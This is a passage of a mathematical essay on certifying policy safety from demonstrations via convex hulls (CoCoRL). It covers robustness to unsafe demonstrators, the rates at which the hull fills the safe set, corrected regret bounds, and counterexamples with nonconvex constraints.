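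In one dimension, if at most $m$ demonstrations are unsafe, the learner sorts the demonstrations and discards the $m$ lowest and the $m$ highest. For example, if seven drivers average speeds of 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.6, and at most one is unsafe, the certified speeds run from 0.5 to 0.9. The learner discards the slowest driver as well because the limit could be a minimum speed.

#### How many demonstrations this takes

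The certified set is guaranteed not to be empty if there are at least $m(d+1)+1$ demonstrations. Each group leaves out $m$ demonstrations, so any $d+1$ groups together leave out at most $m(d+1)$. At least one demonstration therefore belongs to all $d+1$ groups, and their hulls share that point. *Helly's theorem* states that if every $d+1$ sets in a finite collection of convex sets in $d$ dimensions have a common point, then the whole collection has one, so the hulls of all the groups share a point. With four features ($d=4$) and up to five unsafe demonstrations ($m=5$), 26 demonstrations are enough.

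With fewer demonstrations than the minimum, the certified set can be empty. If one of the drivers A, B and C may be unsafe, the hulls of the pairs are the three sides of the triangle, which have no common point, so the set is empty. Adding D brings the number of drivers to four, the minimum for two features and one unsafe driver. Each group of three drivers now forms half of the square, and the only point in all four halves is the centre, $(0.9,\ 0.65)$. Its hidden cost is 0.775, so it is safe. The certified set has shrunk from a square that was 44% unsafe to a single safe policy. Adding demonstrations can only enlarge the certified set as long as $m$ stays the same.

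The tolerable share of unsafe demonstrations is thus just under $1/(d+1)$, or 20% with four features and 4.8% with 20. With an occupancy measure over thousands of states and actions, this share is close to zero, so using few features matters even more here than it does for computation.

### The safe area in distributed computing

This construction comes from *Byzantine vector consensus*, a problem in distributed computing. Each computer in a network holds a vector, and the working computers must agree on one vector in the hull of their own inputs, even though up to $f$ computers may be faulty and send arbitrary or malicious data. In *Byzantine Vector Consensus in Complete Graphs*, Vaidya and Garg (2013) propose choosing a point in the intersection of the hulls of all groups that leave out $f$ inputs. This intersection is the set above with $f$ in place of $m$, and later papers call it the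 *safe area*.

If at most $f$ of $(d+1)f+1$ points in $\mathbb{R}^d$ are faulty, there is always a point guaranteed to lie in the hull of the correct ones. By Tverberg's theorem, the points can be split into $f+1$ groups whose hulls have a common point. The faulty points can affect at most $f$ of these groups, so at least one group contains only correct points, and the common point lies in its hull. Reaching agreement between computers also takes at least $3f+1$ of them, because faulty ones may tell different neighbours different things. A single learner with a fixed set of recordings doesn't have this problem.

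Vaidya and Garg also show why one cannot discard extreme values in each coordinate separately. In their example, the working computers hold the vectors $(⅔, ⅙, ⅙)$, $(⅙, ⅔, ⅙)$ and $(⅙, ⅙, ⅔)$. Reaching consensus on each coordinate separately could produce $(⅙, ⅙, ⅙)$, which is outside the hull because its entries add up to ½ instead of 1. If the vectors were the shares of time a car spends in three lanes, no policy could match the result.

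Coordinate-by-coordinate trimming is correct if the true safe set is an axis-aligned box, and it needs far fewer demonstrations than a method that assumes only convexity. *General Convex Agreement with Near-Optimal Communication* (2026) extends the safe area to other notions of convexity. This generalized safe area is nonempty if the number of faulty inputs is less than the total number of inputs divided by the *Helly number*, which is $d+1$ for ordinary convex sets and 2 for boxes in any dimension. With 20 features and up to five unsafe demonstrations, a learner needs 106 demonstrations if it assumes only convexity, but 11 if it can assume a box.

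Some work on consensus comes close to learning from demonstrations. Vaidya and Garg remark that if the feasible solutions of an optimisation problem form a convex set and every working computer proposes a feasible one, the solution they agree on is feasible too. In *Resilient Distributed Vector Consensus Using Centerpoint*, Abbas, Shabbir and colleagues (2020) consider robots that must meet without drifting out of their original region into an unsafe one. They show that the points a robot can safely move towards are essentially the interior points of sufficient Tukey depth. In *Byzantine Convex Consensus*, Tseng and Vaidya (2013) have the computers agree on the largest possible region, which is closer to what a planner needs than a single point.

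Neither these papers nor Lindner and colleagues apply the safe area to demonstrations. The proof holds for demonstrations without changes, but no experiments show how much of a realistic hull would remain.

### Computing the set, and combining both repairs

Listing all the groups quickly becomes impractical. The linear program of Vaidya and Garg finds one point of the set, but with 26 demonstrations, four features and $m = 5$, it covers 65,780 groups using about 1.4 million variables. With 200 demonstrations, there are over 2.5 billion groups.

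Looking for the facets is easier. *How to Find a Point in the Convex Hull Privately* states that if the set has full dimension, each facet lies on a hyperplane through $d$ of the demonstrations with exactly $m$ others strictly on one side. In four dimensions, this means checking 14,950 hyperplanes for 26 demonstrations and about 65 million for 200. The facets found this way give linear inequalities, which CoCoRL could use as constraints just as it uses those from the ordinary hull.

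With many features, even this is too slow, but a single deep point can still be found and its policy used as a safe fallback. *Near-Optimal Centerpoints in Polynomial Time in the Ambient Dimension* (Dutta and Pisula, 2026) gives a randomised algorithm for finding such a point, with a running time that grows roughly as $d^{5.5}$. It guarantees a depth, measured as a share of the demonstrations, proportional to $1/(d \log d \log\log d)$, which is only slightly worse than the best possible $1/(d+1)$. Earlier practical algorithms guaranteed about $1/(2d^2)$.

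Tukey depth also reduces the number of trips needed to control measurement error. A demonstrator is bad if the policy is unsafe or if any of its estimated costs is more than $\varepsilon$ too high. If at most $m$ demonstrators are bad, every point of depth $m+1$ among the estimates lies in the hull of the good ones and is therefore ε-safe. The engineer then only has to ensure that no more than $m$ estimates fail, rather than that all are accurate. If all 200 demonstrators in the earlier calculation are safe and their errors are independent, allowing for five bad estimates lowers the requirement from 1,937 trips each to 1,215. However, the certified set is smaller, and each unsafe driver the engineer allows for leaves room for one fewer bad estimate.

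## Probability results on how fast the hull grows

The convex hull of safe demonstrations is safe regardless of who supplies them, but its size depends on the demonstrators. A new demonstration enlarges the hull only if it falls outside the current one. Calculating how often this happens requires an assumption about the demonstrators. The simplest is that each is an independent random draw from the same population, like drivers recorded at random at one crossroads. In what follows, all demonstrations are safe and the learner knows their feature expectations exactly, so there is no estimation error.

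### How often the next demonstration falls outside

Let $V_k$ be the number of vertices of the hull of $k$ demonstrations. The statistician Bradley Efron proved in 1965 that

$$P(\text{demonstration } k+1 \text{ falls outside the hull of the first } k) = \frac{\mathbb{E}[V_{k+1}]}{k+1}$$

*Adaptive estimation of convex and polytopal density support* (Brunel, 2013) gives a short proof. Among $k+1$ demonstrations, one lies outside the hull of the other $k$ exactly when it is a vertex of the hull of all $k+1$, so the expected number of such demonstrations is $\mathbb{E}[V_{k+1}]$. The order of the draws does not matter, so each demonstration is equally likely to be one of them. The last demonstration therefore lies outside the hull of the first $k$ with probability $\mathbb{E}[V_{k+1}]/(k+1)$.

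Engineers can use Efron's identity to quickly estimate the chance that the next demonstration falls outside the hull. If 40 of 200 demonstrations are vertices, that chance is roughly 20%. The estimate is rough because the identity is about averages over many possible data sets. For a firmer estimate, they can record 100 more drivers and count how many of the new demonstrations fall outside the existing hull. If 20 do, a 95% confidence interval for the true chance runs from about 13% to 29%.

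*Uniform deviation and moment inequalities for random polytopes with general densities* (Brunel, 2017) states the identity for any distribution, but the identity needs a small correction when demonstrations can repeat exactly. If every driver follows the same policy, the hull is a single point with one vertex, yet no new driver falls outside it. The identity still holds if we count only the vertices that exactly one demonstrator occupies.

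A low percentage means that the hull covers the demonstrators' habits, but it doesn't measure how much of the true safe set they have explored. Suppose, as in the driving example, that any combination of speed and closeness is safe if the two add up to at most 1.6, but that all the drivers in one town have speeds between 0.5 and 0.7 and closeness between 0.2 and 0.4. After 1,000 drivers, the chance that the next falls outside the hull may be below 2%. The hull still covers at most 3% of the safe combinations, and recording another million drivers from the same town would not raise that limit.

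### Missing volume when demonstrations are spread evenly

In the best-studied case, demonstrations are drawn uniformly at random from the true safe set. The chance that the next one falls outside the hull then equals the share of the safe set's volume that the hull is missing. How fast this share shrinks with the number of demonstrations $k$ depends on the shape of the set. In $d$ dimensions, the share is of order $k^{-2/(d+1)}$ if the boundary is smoothly curved, like that of a ball, and $(\ln k)^{d-1}/k$ if the set is a polytope.

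Brunel's survey of convex set estimation also gives the constant for polytopes, from a theorem by Bárány and Buchta. It depends on the number of *flags*, which in three dimensions are the ways to pick a face, an edge of that face and an end of that edge. A polytope with $T$ flags has a missing share of approximately

$$\frac{T}{(d+1)^{d-1}(d-1)!}\cdot\frac{(\ln k)^{d-1}}{k}$$

A square has eight flags (four sides with two ends each), so the formula reduces to $\frac{8}{3}(\ln k)/k$. For a disc, the missing share is about $3.38\,k^{-2/3}$.

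| True safe set | Rate | Missing share with 1,000 demonstrations |
|---|---|---|
| Square | $(\ln k)/k$ | 1.8% |
| Disc | $k^{-2/3}$ | 3.4% |
| Cube | $(\ln k)^2/k$ | about 7% |
| Ball in three dimensions | $k^{-1/2}$ | about 14% |

By Efron's identity, about 18 of the 1,000 points in the square are hull vertices, compared with about 34 in the disc. The expected missing shares for the disc and the ball are worst cases. According to a theorem by Groemer that the survey cites, no convex set has a larger expected missing share than an ellipsoid, and stretching a ball into an ellipsoid does not change its share.

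Brunel (2013) proved that no estimator of a convex set can improve on the hull's worst-case error order of $k^{-2/(d+1)}$, even if it can include points outside the hull. If the set is known to be a polytope with at most $r$ vertices, however, the smallest such polytope containing the data has an error of order $r(\ln k)/k$ in any dimension, though like an enlarged hull, it is not a certificate.

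Many realistic constraints are partly curved and partly flat. Besau, Gusakova and Thäle (2024), in *Random polytopes in convex bodies*, studied products of balls, in which each group of features has its own round limit, independent of the others. The missing share is then of order

$$k^{-2/(m+1)}(\ln k)^{g-1}$$

where $m$ is the size of the largest group and $g$ is the number of groups of that size. With four features, for example, one joint limit on all of them gives $k^{-2/5}$. Two separate limits on two features each give $k^{-2/3}\ln k$, which shrinks much faster, and four separate intervals give the rate for a cube, $(\ln k)^3/k$. So the number of features that trade off against one another can matter more than the total. This regularity is unusual: Besau and colleagues recall an older theorem by Bárány and Larman that for most convex sets, in a technical sense, the missing volume swings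 between the smooth and the polytope rates forever as $k$ grows.

Real demonstrations are not spread evenly, because careful drivers stay away from the limits. Brunel proves that as long as the density of demonstrations has an upper bound, the chance that the next one falls outside the hull still shrinks at least as fast as $k^{-2/(d+1)}$. The guarantee for the missing volume is weaker. If the density falls to zero in proportion to the distance from the boundary, the bound for two features loosens from $k^{-2/3}$ to $k^{-1/3}$. Leaving constants aside, the bound for 1,000 demonstrations from careful drivers is then about the same as for 32 evenly spread ones.

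### What more features do to the hull

With a smoothly curved safe set, halving the missing share takes $2^{(d+1)/2}$ times as many demonstrations. This factor is 2.8 for two features, 5.7 for four and 1,448 for 20. These numbers are optimistic, because the rates only apply once the hull fills most of the set. For example, the polytope formula gives a missing share of 16% for a ten-dimensional cube and 1,000 demonstrations, which is far too low because the formula keeps only the term that dominates for very large $k$.

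A 1986 argument by György Elekes bounds the hull's volume for any number of demonstrations, wherever they are placed. Let the true safe set be a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions, centred at the origin. For each demonstration $x_i$, take the ball whose diameter is the segment from the origin to $x_i$. Its radius is at most ½, so its volume is at most $2^{-d}$ of the safe set's. These smaller balls cover the hull. If a point $y$ were outside all of them, $y \cdot (y - x_i)$ would be positive for every $i$. But if $y$ were also in the hull, it would be a weighted average of the $x_i$, and averaging these positive numbers with the same weights would give $y \cdot (y - y) = 0$, a contradiction. The hull of $N$ demonstrations therefore fills at most $N \cdot 2^{-d}$ of the safe set.

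The hull of $k$ demonstrations therefore fills at most $k/2^d$ of the ball. With 20 features, the hull of 1,000 demonstrations covers less than 0.1% of the safe set, and covering half of it takes at least 524,288 demonstrations.

Far more demonstrations are needed if they are random. *Threshold phenomena for high-dimensional random polytopes* (2018) shows that the hull of random points fills a high-dimensional ball only if the number of points grows faster than exponentially with the dimension. *Phase transition for the volume of high-dimensional random polytopes* (2019) shows that the hull of about $(d/2x)^{d/2}$ points drawn uniformly from a $d$-dimensional ball fills about $e^{-x}$ of its volume. By this formula, filling half the ball in 20 dimensions takes roughly 390 billion points, but this is only a rough guide because the formula describes the limit of many dimensions.

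Cubes are easier to cover if the demonstrations sit at the corners. Covering a cube completely requires a demonstration at every corner, but Dyer, Füredi and McDiarmid proved that the hull of randomly chosen corners contains almost all of the cube's *volume* once their number exceeds about $1.213^d$. In 100 dimensions that is about 240 million of the $2^{100}$ corners. This is still a lot of demonstrations, but it shows how much more a demonstration at a corner contributes than one in the interior.

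### Demonstrators who optimise

Demonstrators with a goal tend to end up at corners of the safe set. If a driver's reward is a weighted sum of the features, and the safe feature expectations form a polytope, then some corner is always among the best safe choices. Once the demonstrators have visited every corner, the hull is the entire true safe set, which never happens when demonstrators are spread evenly over the set.

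Lindner and colleagues use this to prove that CoCoRL eventually loses nothing by restricting itself to the hull. They measure the loss by the *regret*, which is the reward of the best policy in the true safe set minus the reward of the best policy in the certified set. Their Theorem 3 assumes that rewards are linear in the features, that every demonstrator is exactly optimal, and that the reward for the new task comes from the same distribution as the demonstrators' rewards. Let $M$ be the number of corners of the true safe set. The probability of any regret is then at most $\delta$ after

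$$k \ge \frac{\log(\delta/M)}{\log(1-\delta/M)}$$

demonstrations. With 20 corners and $\delta = 0.1$, this is about 1,060.

The proof needs far fewer. Let $p$ be the probability that a random reward makes a particular corner optimal. The planner can suffer regret on account of that corner only if the new task calls for it and none of the $k$ demonstrators chose it, which has probability $p(1-p)^k$. Adding this up over all corners bounds the probability of regret. Lindner and colleagues then treat likely and unlikely corners separately and bound each with some slack. Instead, one can simply maximise $p(1-p)^k$ over $p$. The maximum is at $p = 1/(k+1)$ and is always less than $1/(ek)$, where $e \approx 2.718$. The total is therefore less than $M/(ek)$, and

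$$k \ge \frac{M}{e\,\delta}$$

demonstrations suffice. For 20 corners and $\delta = 0.1$ that is 74, about a fourteenth of the published number.

There is little room for further improvement. Suppose that 19 of the 20 corners have probability 1/75 each and the last has the remaining 56/75. Then it takes 70 demonstrations for the chance that the new task calls for a corner not yet shown to drop below 10%. If all 20 corners are equally likely, it takes 45.

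The number of corners, $M$, is harder to determine than the theorem suggests. Lindner and colleagues put it at the order of $n^{\lfloor d/2 \rfloor}$ for $n$ safety constraints, but this leaves out corners that come from the limits of what any policy can achieve. For example, if there is one state and 1,000 actions whose two features place them on a circle, the set of achievable feature expectations has 1,000 corners even without a binding safety constraint. In a large problem, $M$ can be so big that $M/(e\delta)$ is useless, even though a few corners may account for nearly all the rewards that people actually have.

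The corrected version of Efron's identity is useful here because it doesn't require knowing $M$. If 200 optimal demonstrators are at 30 corners, and ten of those corners have only one demonstrator each, the chance that the next reward has its optimum at an unseen corner is about 10/200, or 5%. This is the Good–Turing estimate, which ecologists use to judge how many species they have yet to find.

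These results depend on the new task resembling the old ones. If every demonstrator turns left or right, the corner that is best for driving straight may never appear, and neither Theorem 3 nor the count of rare corners would reveal this. When the theorem's conditions hold, a planner hardly needs the rest of the hull, because with a linear reward no policy in it achieves a higher reward than the best demonstrated one.

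### Demonstrators who almost optimise

Nobody drives exactly optimally, so Theorem 4 of Lindner and colleagues replaces exact optimality with a *Boltzmann* model. A demonstrator picks a safe policy at random, with a probability density proportional to $\exp(\beta \times \text{reward})$. With $\beta = 0$ the choice is completely random, and as $\beta$ grows it concentrates on the best policies. The theorem states that the probability of any regret is at most $\delta$ after

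$$k \ge \frac{\log(\delta/M)}{\log\left(1-\exp(-\beta d/(1-\gamma))\right)}$$

demonstrations.

The formula cannot be right. For a square safe set with two features, $\gamma = 0.5$, $\delta = 0.1$ and nearly random demonstrators with $\beta = 0.001$, it gives 0.67, so one demonstration should be enough. But the hull of one demonstration is a single point somewhere in the middle of the square, and almost any new task has a better policy at one of the corners.

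The mistake is in a lemma that bounds the density of each policy from below and then uses this bound as the probability that a demonstrator picks a given corner. With a continuum of policies, the probability of picking any exact point is zero. Almost every demonstrator stops slightly short of the corner, so there is nearly always some regret, however large $k$ is. The lemma also assumes that the set of safe policies has a volume of at most one, and its proof ends with $d^2$ where the statement has $d$. The argument could be repaired for demonstrators who choose from a finite list of policies that includes the corners, but the lower bound would then have to be divided by the length of the list.

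#### A bound on the size of the regret

The regret still becomes *small*. Suppose that the demonstrators' choices follow the Boltzmann model directly on the polytope of safe feature expectations, and that this polytope has full dimension $d$. Let $\Delta$ be the largest difference in reward between two points of the polytope, under any old or new reward. Let $v$ be the best corner for the new task.

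Shrink the whole polytope towards $v$ until it is $t$ times its original size. By convexity the small copy lies within the polytope, and every point in it is at most $t\Delta$ worse than $v$. It has a share $t^d$ of the volume. The density is everywhere at least $e^{-\beta\Delta}$ times that of an even spread, so each demonstration lands in the small copy with probability at least $e^{-\beta\Delta}t^d$. If even one of them does, the regret is at most $t\Delta$. Hence

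$$P(\text{regret} > t\Delta) \le \left(1-e^{-\beta\Delta}t^d\right)^k \le \exp\left(-k\,e^{-\beta\Delta}\,t^d\right)$$

and integrating over $t$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{regret}] \le \Delta\, e^{\beta\Delta/d}\, k^{-1/d}$$

Unlike Theorem 3, this bound covers any new linear reward, including rewards for tasks that no demonstrator had in mind, but it shrinks slowly as demonstrations are added. To bring the expected regret below 10% of $\Delta$ with completely random demonstrators, the bound requires 100 demonstrations for two features, 10,000 for four and $10^{20}$ for 20. The factor $e^{\beta\Delta/d}$ grows with $\beta$ because demonstrators who strongly prefer other corners rarely come near $v$.

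The rate may be even worse if the randomness is in the policies rather than in their features. If the demonstrators' choices are spread over occupancy measures, which have $D$ free dimensions, the same shrinking argument gives a rate of $k^{-1/D}$. In a grid with 100 cells and four actions, $D$ is 300.

Brunel (2015), in *Uniform Behaviors of Random Polytopes under the Hausdorff Metric*, obtains the same exponent through a statistical analysis. If the density is bounded away from zero, the hull's expected shortfall in any one direction is at most of order $k^{-1/d}$. An older theorem by Rolf Schneider shows that the average shortfall over all directions shrinks at this rate for points drawn uniformly from a polytope, so a better proof could not improve the exponent.

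Polytopes are the easiest sets for the hull to fill by volume but the hardest for it to cover right to the edge, because their corners contain so little volume. *Random approximation of convex bodies in Hausdorff metric* (2024) uses the fact that the point of a polytope farthest from a convex set inside it is always a corner. With 1,000 evenly spread points in a square of side 1, the hull misses only 1.8% of the area and typically comes within 0.001 of each side. But a planner that minimises the sum of the two coordinates falls short by 0.04 on average, 40 times as much as one that minimises a single coordinate. Since planners with linear rewards head for corners, judging the hull by its missing volume overstates how useful it is to them.

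### Measurements on real data

In *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation*, Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun (2021) measured how often new samples fall inside the hull of a data set, though for images rather than policies. They used the standard collections MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR (small photographs) and ImageNet (larger photographs). In one experiment, they used a neural network trained on ImageNet to turn each image into 512 numbers. They kept 10, 20 or 30 of these numbers at random and counted how many test images lay in the hull of the training images.

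| Data set | Training images | Inside with 10 numbers | With 20 | With 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 50,000 | 95% | 52% | 14% |
| CIFAR | 50,000 | 92% | 21% | 0% |
| ImageNet | 1 million | 90% | 26% | 1% |

If training and test images come from the same distribution, Efron's identity implies that about 99% of the million ImageNet images are vertices of the set's convex hull when each image is represented by 30 numbers. With a million demonstrations and 30 features, almost every new demonstration would still enlarge the hull. For someone choosing features for CoCoRL, going from 10 to 30 features matters more than going from 50,000 to a million examples.

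Balestriero and colleagues also used artificial data to test which kind of dimension determines the number of samples needed. When the data lay in a flat four-dimensional subspace of a larger space, the extra dimensions made no difference. When the data lay along a one-dimensional curve that wound through all the dimensions, the number of samples needed grew exponentially with the dimension of the space. So a feature that is a weighted sum of other features does not increase the number of samples needed, but one that depends on them nonlinearly adds a full dimension.

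Their theoretical argument is weaker than their measurements. Theorem 1 of the paper states that, for evenly spread samples in a high-dimensional ball, a new sample almost certainly lands inside the hull once there are more than $2^{d/2}/d$ samples. This contradicts Elekes's bound, which implies that the hull of $2^{d/2}$ samples fills at most $2^{-d/2}$ of the ball, or less than one part in a quadrillion in 100 dimensions. The threshold comes from a paper by Bárány and Füredi about a different event, in which *all* the samples are vertices of the hull at once. Correcting the error strengthens Balestriero and colleagues' conclusion, because it takes even more data than they thought for the hull to contain new samples.

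Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, computed the point in the training images' hull nearest to each test image by solving the same kind of quadratic program that CoCoRL uses to select demonstrations. In raw pixel coordinates, every MNIST and CIFAR-10 test image was outside the hull. The farthest CIFAR-10 image was about 3,500 units away, roughly a quarter of the hull's diameter of 13,621. All the CIFAR-10 test images were still outside the hull in a 64-dimensional layer near the end of a trained network.

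In a reply, *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) examined the last hidden layer of several typical networks and found most test samples inside the training hull. This conflicts with Yousefzadeh's result for a late layer, so whether test samples fall inside the hull seems to depend on the network and on how many directions its last layer actually uses. Bonnasse-Gahot also found that closeness to the training data predicts a network's accuracy better than hull membership does.

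That last finding does not carry over to safety certificates. An image classifier can be right about a picture far outside the hull without anyone needing a proof, but a policy needs a proof that it is safe, and it has none once it is outside the hull. The measurements are therefore a problem for certificates with dozens of features, even though they mattered fairly little for image recognition.

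### Choosing which demonstrations to request

Random drivers mostly repeat what earlier drivers have shown, so it may be better to ask for particular demonstrations. Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) do this with a different kind of learner in *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*. Their algorithm finds where its estimate of the constraint is most uncertain, then chooses a start and a goal that are likely to make the demonstrator move along the constraint there. It learned constraints more accurately than a version that chose starts and goals at random.

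The same idea applies to convex hulls. Each facet of the hull is either part of the true boundary or the place where the data stop, and requesting a demonstration can show which. In the driving example, the slanted facet of the triangle is "speed plus closeness at most 1.55". The engineer asks a driver to make this sum as large as the rules allow. An optimal driver returns a policy with a sum of 1.6, which is a new vertex beyond the facet. If the largest possible sum had been 1.55, the facet would have been part of the true boundary and the engineer could have left it unchanged.

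If the demonstrators answer with exact corners, then once the hull has some volume, every request of this kind either finds a new corner of the true safe set or confirms one of its facets. The number of requests is therefore at most the number of corners plus the number of facets. A polygon with 20 corners needs at most 40 requests, after which the hull is certain to be complete. With 74 random optimal demonstrators, the chance that the next task requires a missing corner could still be as high as 10%.

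In high dimensions there are too many corners and facets to go through them all, so the engineer has to pick the directions that future tasks are likely to need. If the next task is known and its reward is linear, one optimal demonstration of that task is enough to remove all regret.

Requests like these also make the demonstrators' job more dangerous. A driver who chooses freely can leave a margin, but one asked to go as fast and as close as the rules allow may misjudge the limit and cross it. Part of the hull would then be unsafe, as with the reckless driver D in the earlier example.

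## Counterexamples with nonconvex constraints

More demonstrations improve the hull only if the true safe set is convex. Otherwise they can enlarge the unsafe part of the certified set, and this error can't be detected from safe demonstrations alone.

Suppose a robot may go anywhere in the plane except into a disc of radius 0.5 centred at the origin. One safe path passes above the disc through $(0,1)$, and another passes below it through $(0,-1)$. The midpoint of these two points is the centre of the disc, so treating the convex hull of the paths as safe would certify a position inside the obstacle.

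If demonstrators also pass through $(0.2,1)$ and $(0.2,-1)$, the hull of the four points is a strip that covers a quarter of the disc. If their crossing points range from −0.5 to 0.5 on both sides, the hull covers the whole disc. Adding points never shrinks a hull, so no further safe demonstration can correct the error.

Demonstrations on one side of the obstacle are enough to cause the failure. Suppose the upper path runs in straight lines from $(-2,0)$ to $(0,1)$ to $(2,0)$, never coming closer than 0.89 to the origin. Its hull is a triangle that contains the upper half of the disc. In general, the hull of any single path around an obstacle contains the straight segment from start to goal, even if that segment crosses the obstacle. Adding the mirror-image path below expands the triangle to a rhombus of area 4, and the disc takes up about 20% of it.

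This failure affects hulls of states but not hulls of occupancy measures. A policy that picks one of the two paths at random never enters the disc, and neither does any other policy whose occupancy measure lies in the hull of the two paths' occupancy measures.

If someone known to take the shortest permitted path makes a detour, this can expose the problem, because some state on the straight line must be unsafe. But Chou and colleagues prove that this reasoning can identify unsafe states only within one step of the obstacle's boundary, because every other state on the rejected path must already be known to be safe. With steps of length 0.1, the inner part of the disc, up to a radius of 0.4, would remain unknown.

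### Imitation learners that average two routes

*Behaviour cloning* trains a program to reproduce the demonstrated action in each situation, usually by minimising the squared error. *Diffusion-2BC* (Machado and Antonelo, 2026) explains that the best prediction under squared error is the mean of the demonstrated actions. This mean may differ from every demonstrated action. If half the drivers steer 30° left around a tree and half steer 30° right, the mean is straight ahead.

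*Joint Flow Trajectory Optimization For Feasible Robot Motion Generation from Video Demonstrations* (2025) shows this on a real robot arm that carries a measuring tape past an obstacle. Some human demonstrations went in front of the obstacle and others behind it. Minimising the distance to all the demonstrations produced a path that headed through the obstacle and bent upward to compensate. A method that sought regions where demonstrations were dense reproduced one of the two routes. *ODE Policy* (2026) describes a similar test in simulation, where a wall has four gaps with 50 demonstrations through each. A policy that averages the routes hits the wall.

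*Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports simulations of a robot that first chose a passage between obstacles and then an action. It succeeded in 96.5% of test cases with familiar numbers of obstacles and 95.2% with new ones. Four other methods that learned from fixed recordings reached at most 43% and 20%. Averaging may explain only part of the gap, because a policy can also fail by switching between routes along the way.

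Averaging is often harmless in standard robot benchmarks. In *Much Ado About Noising*, Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues (2025) compared methods on 28 benchmarks and found that, on most of them, ordinary regression did as well as methods that model several alternatives. On three tasks, replacing randomly sampled actions with the mean of 64 samples reduced success only from 97% to 95%, 99% to 97% and 80% to 76%. They found no distinct groups of actions, even in situations chosen for their ambiguity. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) also found few situations with clearly separate alternatives in standard simulations.

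These results provide little evidence about whether a hull is safe. A cloned policy uses one average in each situation, but the hull certifies every average of the demonstrated states, including states from different situations, so a single unsafe average invalidates the certificate.

### Which everyday constraints are convex

Averaging two safe examples is a quick way to find nonconvex constraints:

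| Rule | Two safe examples | Their average | Is the rule convex? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive at 50 km/h or less | 50 km/h east; 50 km/h north | 35 km/h north-east | Yes |
| Keep a tank at 60–80 °C and 1–2 bar | 60 °C at 2 bar; 80 °C at 1 bar | 70 °C at 1.5 bar | Yes |
| Push with a force of at most 10 N | 10 N left; 10 N right | No force | Yes |
| Spend at most €100 on food and fuel | €100 on food; €100 on fuel | €50 on each | Yes |
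| Stay at least 1 m from a post | 1 m west of it; 1 m east of it | At the post | No |
| Fly at 100 knots or more | 100 knots east; 100 knots west | Standing still | No |
| Run a pump at 40% power or more, or turn it off | Off; 60% | 30% | No |
| Face within 20° of north | 350°; 10° | 180°, due south | No |

Each of the first four rules can be proved convex, though one safe average is not enough to prove it. Speed and force are lengths of vectors, and the length of an average is at most the average of the lengths, so upper limits on them are convex. The tank and budget limits are convex because they are linear. Reversing the inequality can destroy convexity, as it does for the aircraft's minimum speed.

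A minimum-distance constraint is sometimes convex. If a car always follows another in the same lane, it only has to keep one number, the gap, above a threshold. In an open car park, the same constraint excludes a region surrounding the other car, so the safe set is nonconvex.

The set of points that satisfy several convex constraints is convex, but adding one nonconvex constraint can make it nonconvex. Robot arms are a common example. An arm may be able to reach the same hand position with its elbow up or down, and averaging the joint angles of the two poses may put the hand somewhere else. Datres and colleagues point out that using only one of the poses removes alternatives that the robot may need near obstacles or joint limits.

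### Certifying visited states or grid cells

The most cautious fix is to certify only the states that demonstrators visited. This assumes nothing about the shape of the true safe set, but it leaves even the line between two consecutive recorded states uncertified. In some of Chou and colleagues' experiments, such lines cross the forbidden region, because the simulated robot moves in steps and only the recorded positions have to be safe.

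Chou and colleagues treat every visited grid cell as safe, which is valid only if no cell contains both safe and unsafe states. A square grid cannot meet this condition for a round obstacle. For example, a safe path through $(0.1,\ 0.55)$ would certify the whole cell $[0,\ 0.2] \times [0.4,\ 0.6]$, including $(0.1,\ 0.45)$, which is inside the disc. Smaller cells reduce this error but require more demonstrations.

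The number of cells also grows exponentially with the number of features. Ten divisions per feature give 100 cells for two features and $10^{20}$ for 20. For this reason, Chou and colleagues call the grid their method's largest shortcoming.

### Balls around demonstrations

An engineer can certify a region around each demonstration if the constraint cannot change too quickly. Let $g(x)$ measure how safe a state is, with $g(x) \ge 0$ for safe states. The function has *Lipschitz constant* $L$ if its values at two states never differ by more than $L$ times the distance between them. If a demonstration at $x$ has a margin of $g(x) = m$, then any state $y$ within a distance of $m/L$ satisfies

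$$g(y) \ge m - L\,\|x-y\| \ge 0$$

and is safe. The certified set is the union of these balls of radius $m/L$. It can curve around obstacles and have holes.

In the example, let $g$ be the distance to the edge of the disc, so $L = 1$. The demonstration at $(0,1)$ has a margin of 0.5, and its ball just touches the disc. If the engineer overestimates $L$ as 2, the radius falls to 0.25 and the certificate is still correct. If the engineer underestimates it as 0.5, the radius is 1 and the ball reaches the centre of the disc. Safety therefore requires an upper bound on $L$.

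*Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) assumes a known Lipschitz constant $L$ and a starting set of safe controller settings. It argues that engineers can judge a bound on $L$ more intuitively than the assumption behind SafeOpt, an earlier method, and says they can approximate $L$ from data. But the steepest slope between exact measurements is at most $L$ and may be smaller, so using it as $L$ could make the balls too large. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) makes the same assumptions about states, with a known transition function and noisy safety measurements. If the measured margin $m$ could be too high by $\varepsilon$, the safe radius is $(m-\varepsilon)/L$.

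These methods require margin measurements as well as safe demonstrations. If a state is known only to be safe, its margin could be zero, and its certified ball would then be a single point. With a sensor that measures the margin, a learner can move within a certified ball, measure again and certify another ball around its new state. Exploration can therefore enlarge the certified set, unlike exploration inside a convex hull.

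### The r-convex hull

The *r-convex hull* requires a minimum obstacle size but no margins. A point belongs to it if every open ball of radius $r$ that contains the point also contains a demonstration. Cuevas, Fraiman and Pateiro-López (2011), in *On statistical properties of sets fulfilling rolling-type conditions*, describe the ordinary hull the same way, with half-spaces in place of balls. Brunel notes that convexity is the limit as $r$ goes to infinity.

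The r-convex hull is safe if the forbidden region is a union of open balls of radius $r$. The demonstrations are safe, so none of them lies in any of these balls, and every forbidden point is therefore outside the hull. No larger set can be certified under this assumption, because any point outside the hull lies in some open ball of radius $r$ that contains no demonstrations, and that ball could be the entire forbidden region.

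For the disc, $r$ can be any radius up to 0.5, because the disc is then a union of discs of radius $r$. A smaller $r$ may shrink the certified set. With $r = 1$ and demonstrations packed closely around the obstacle, no empty ball would reach the centre, and the hull would certify the whole disc as safe.

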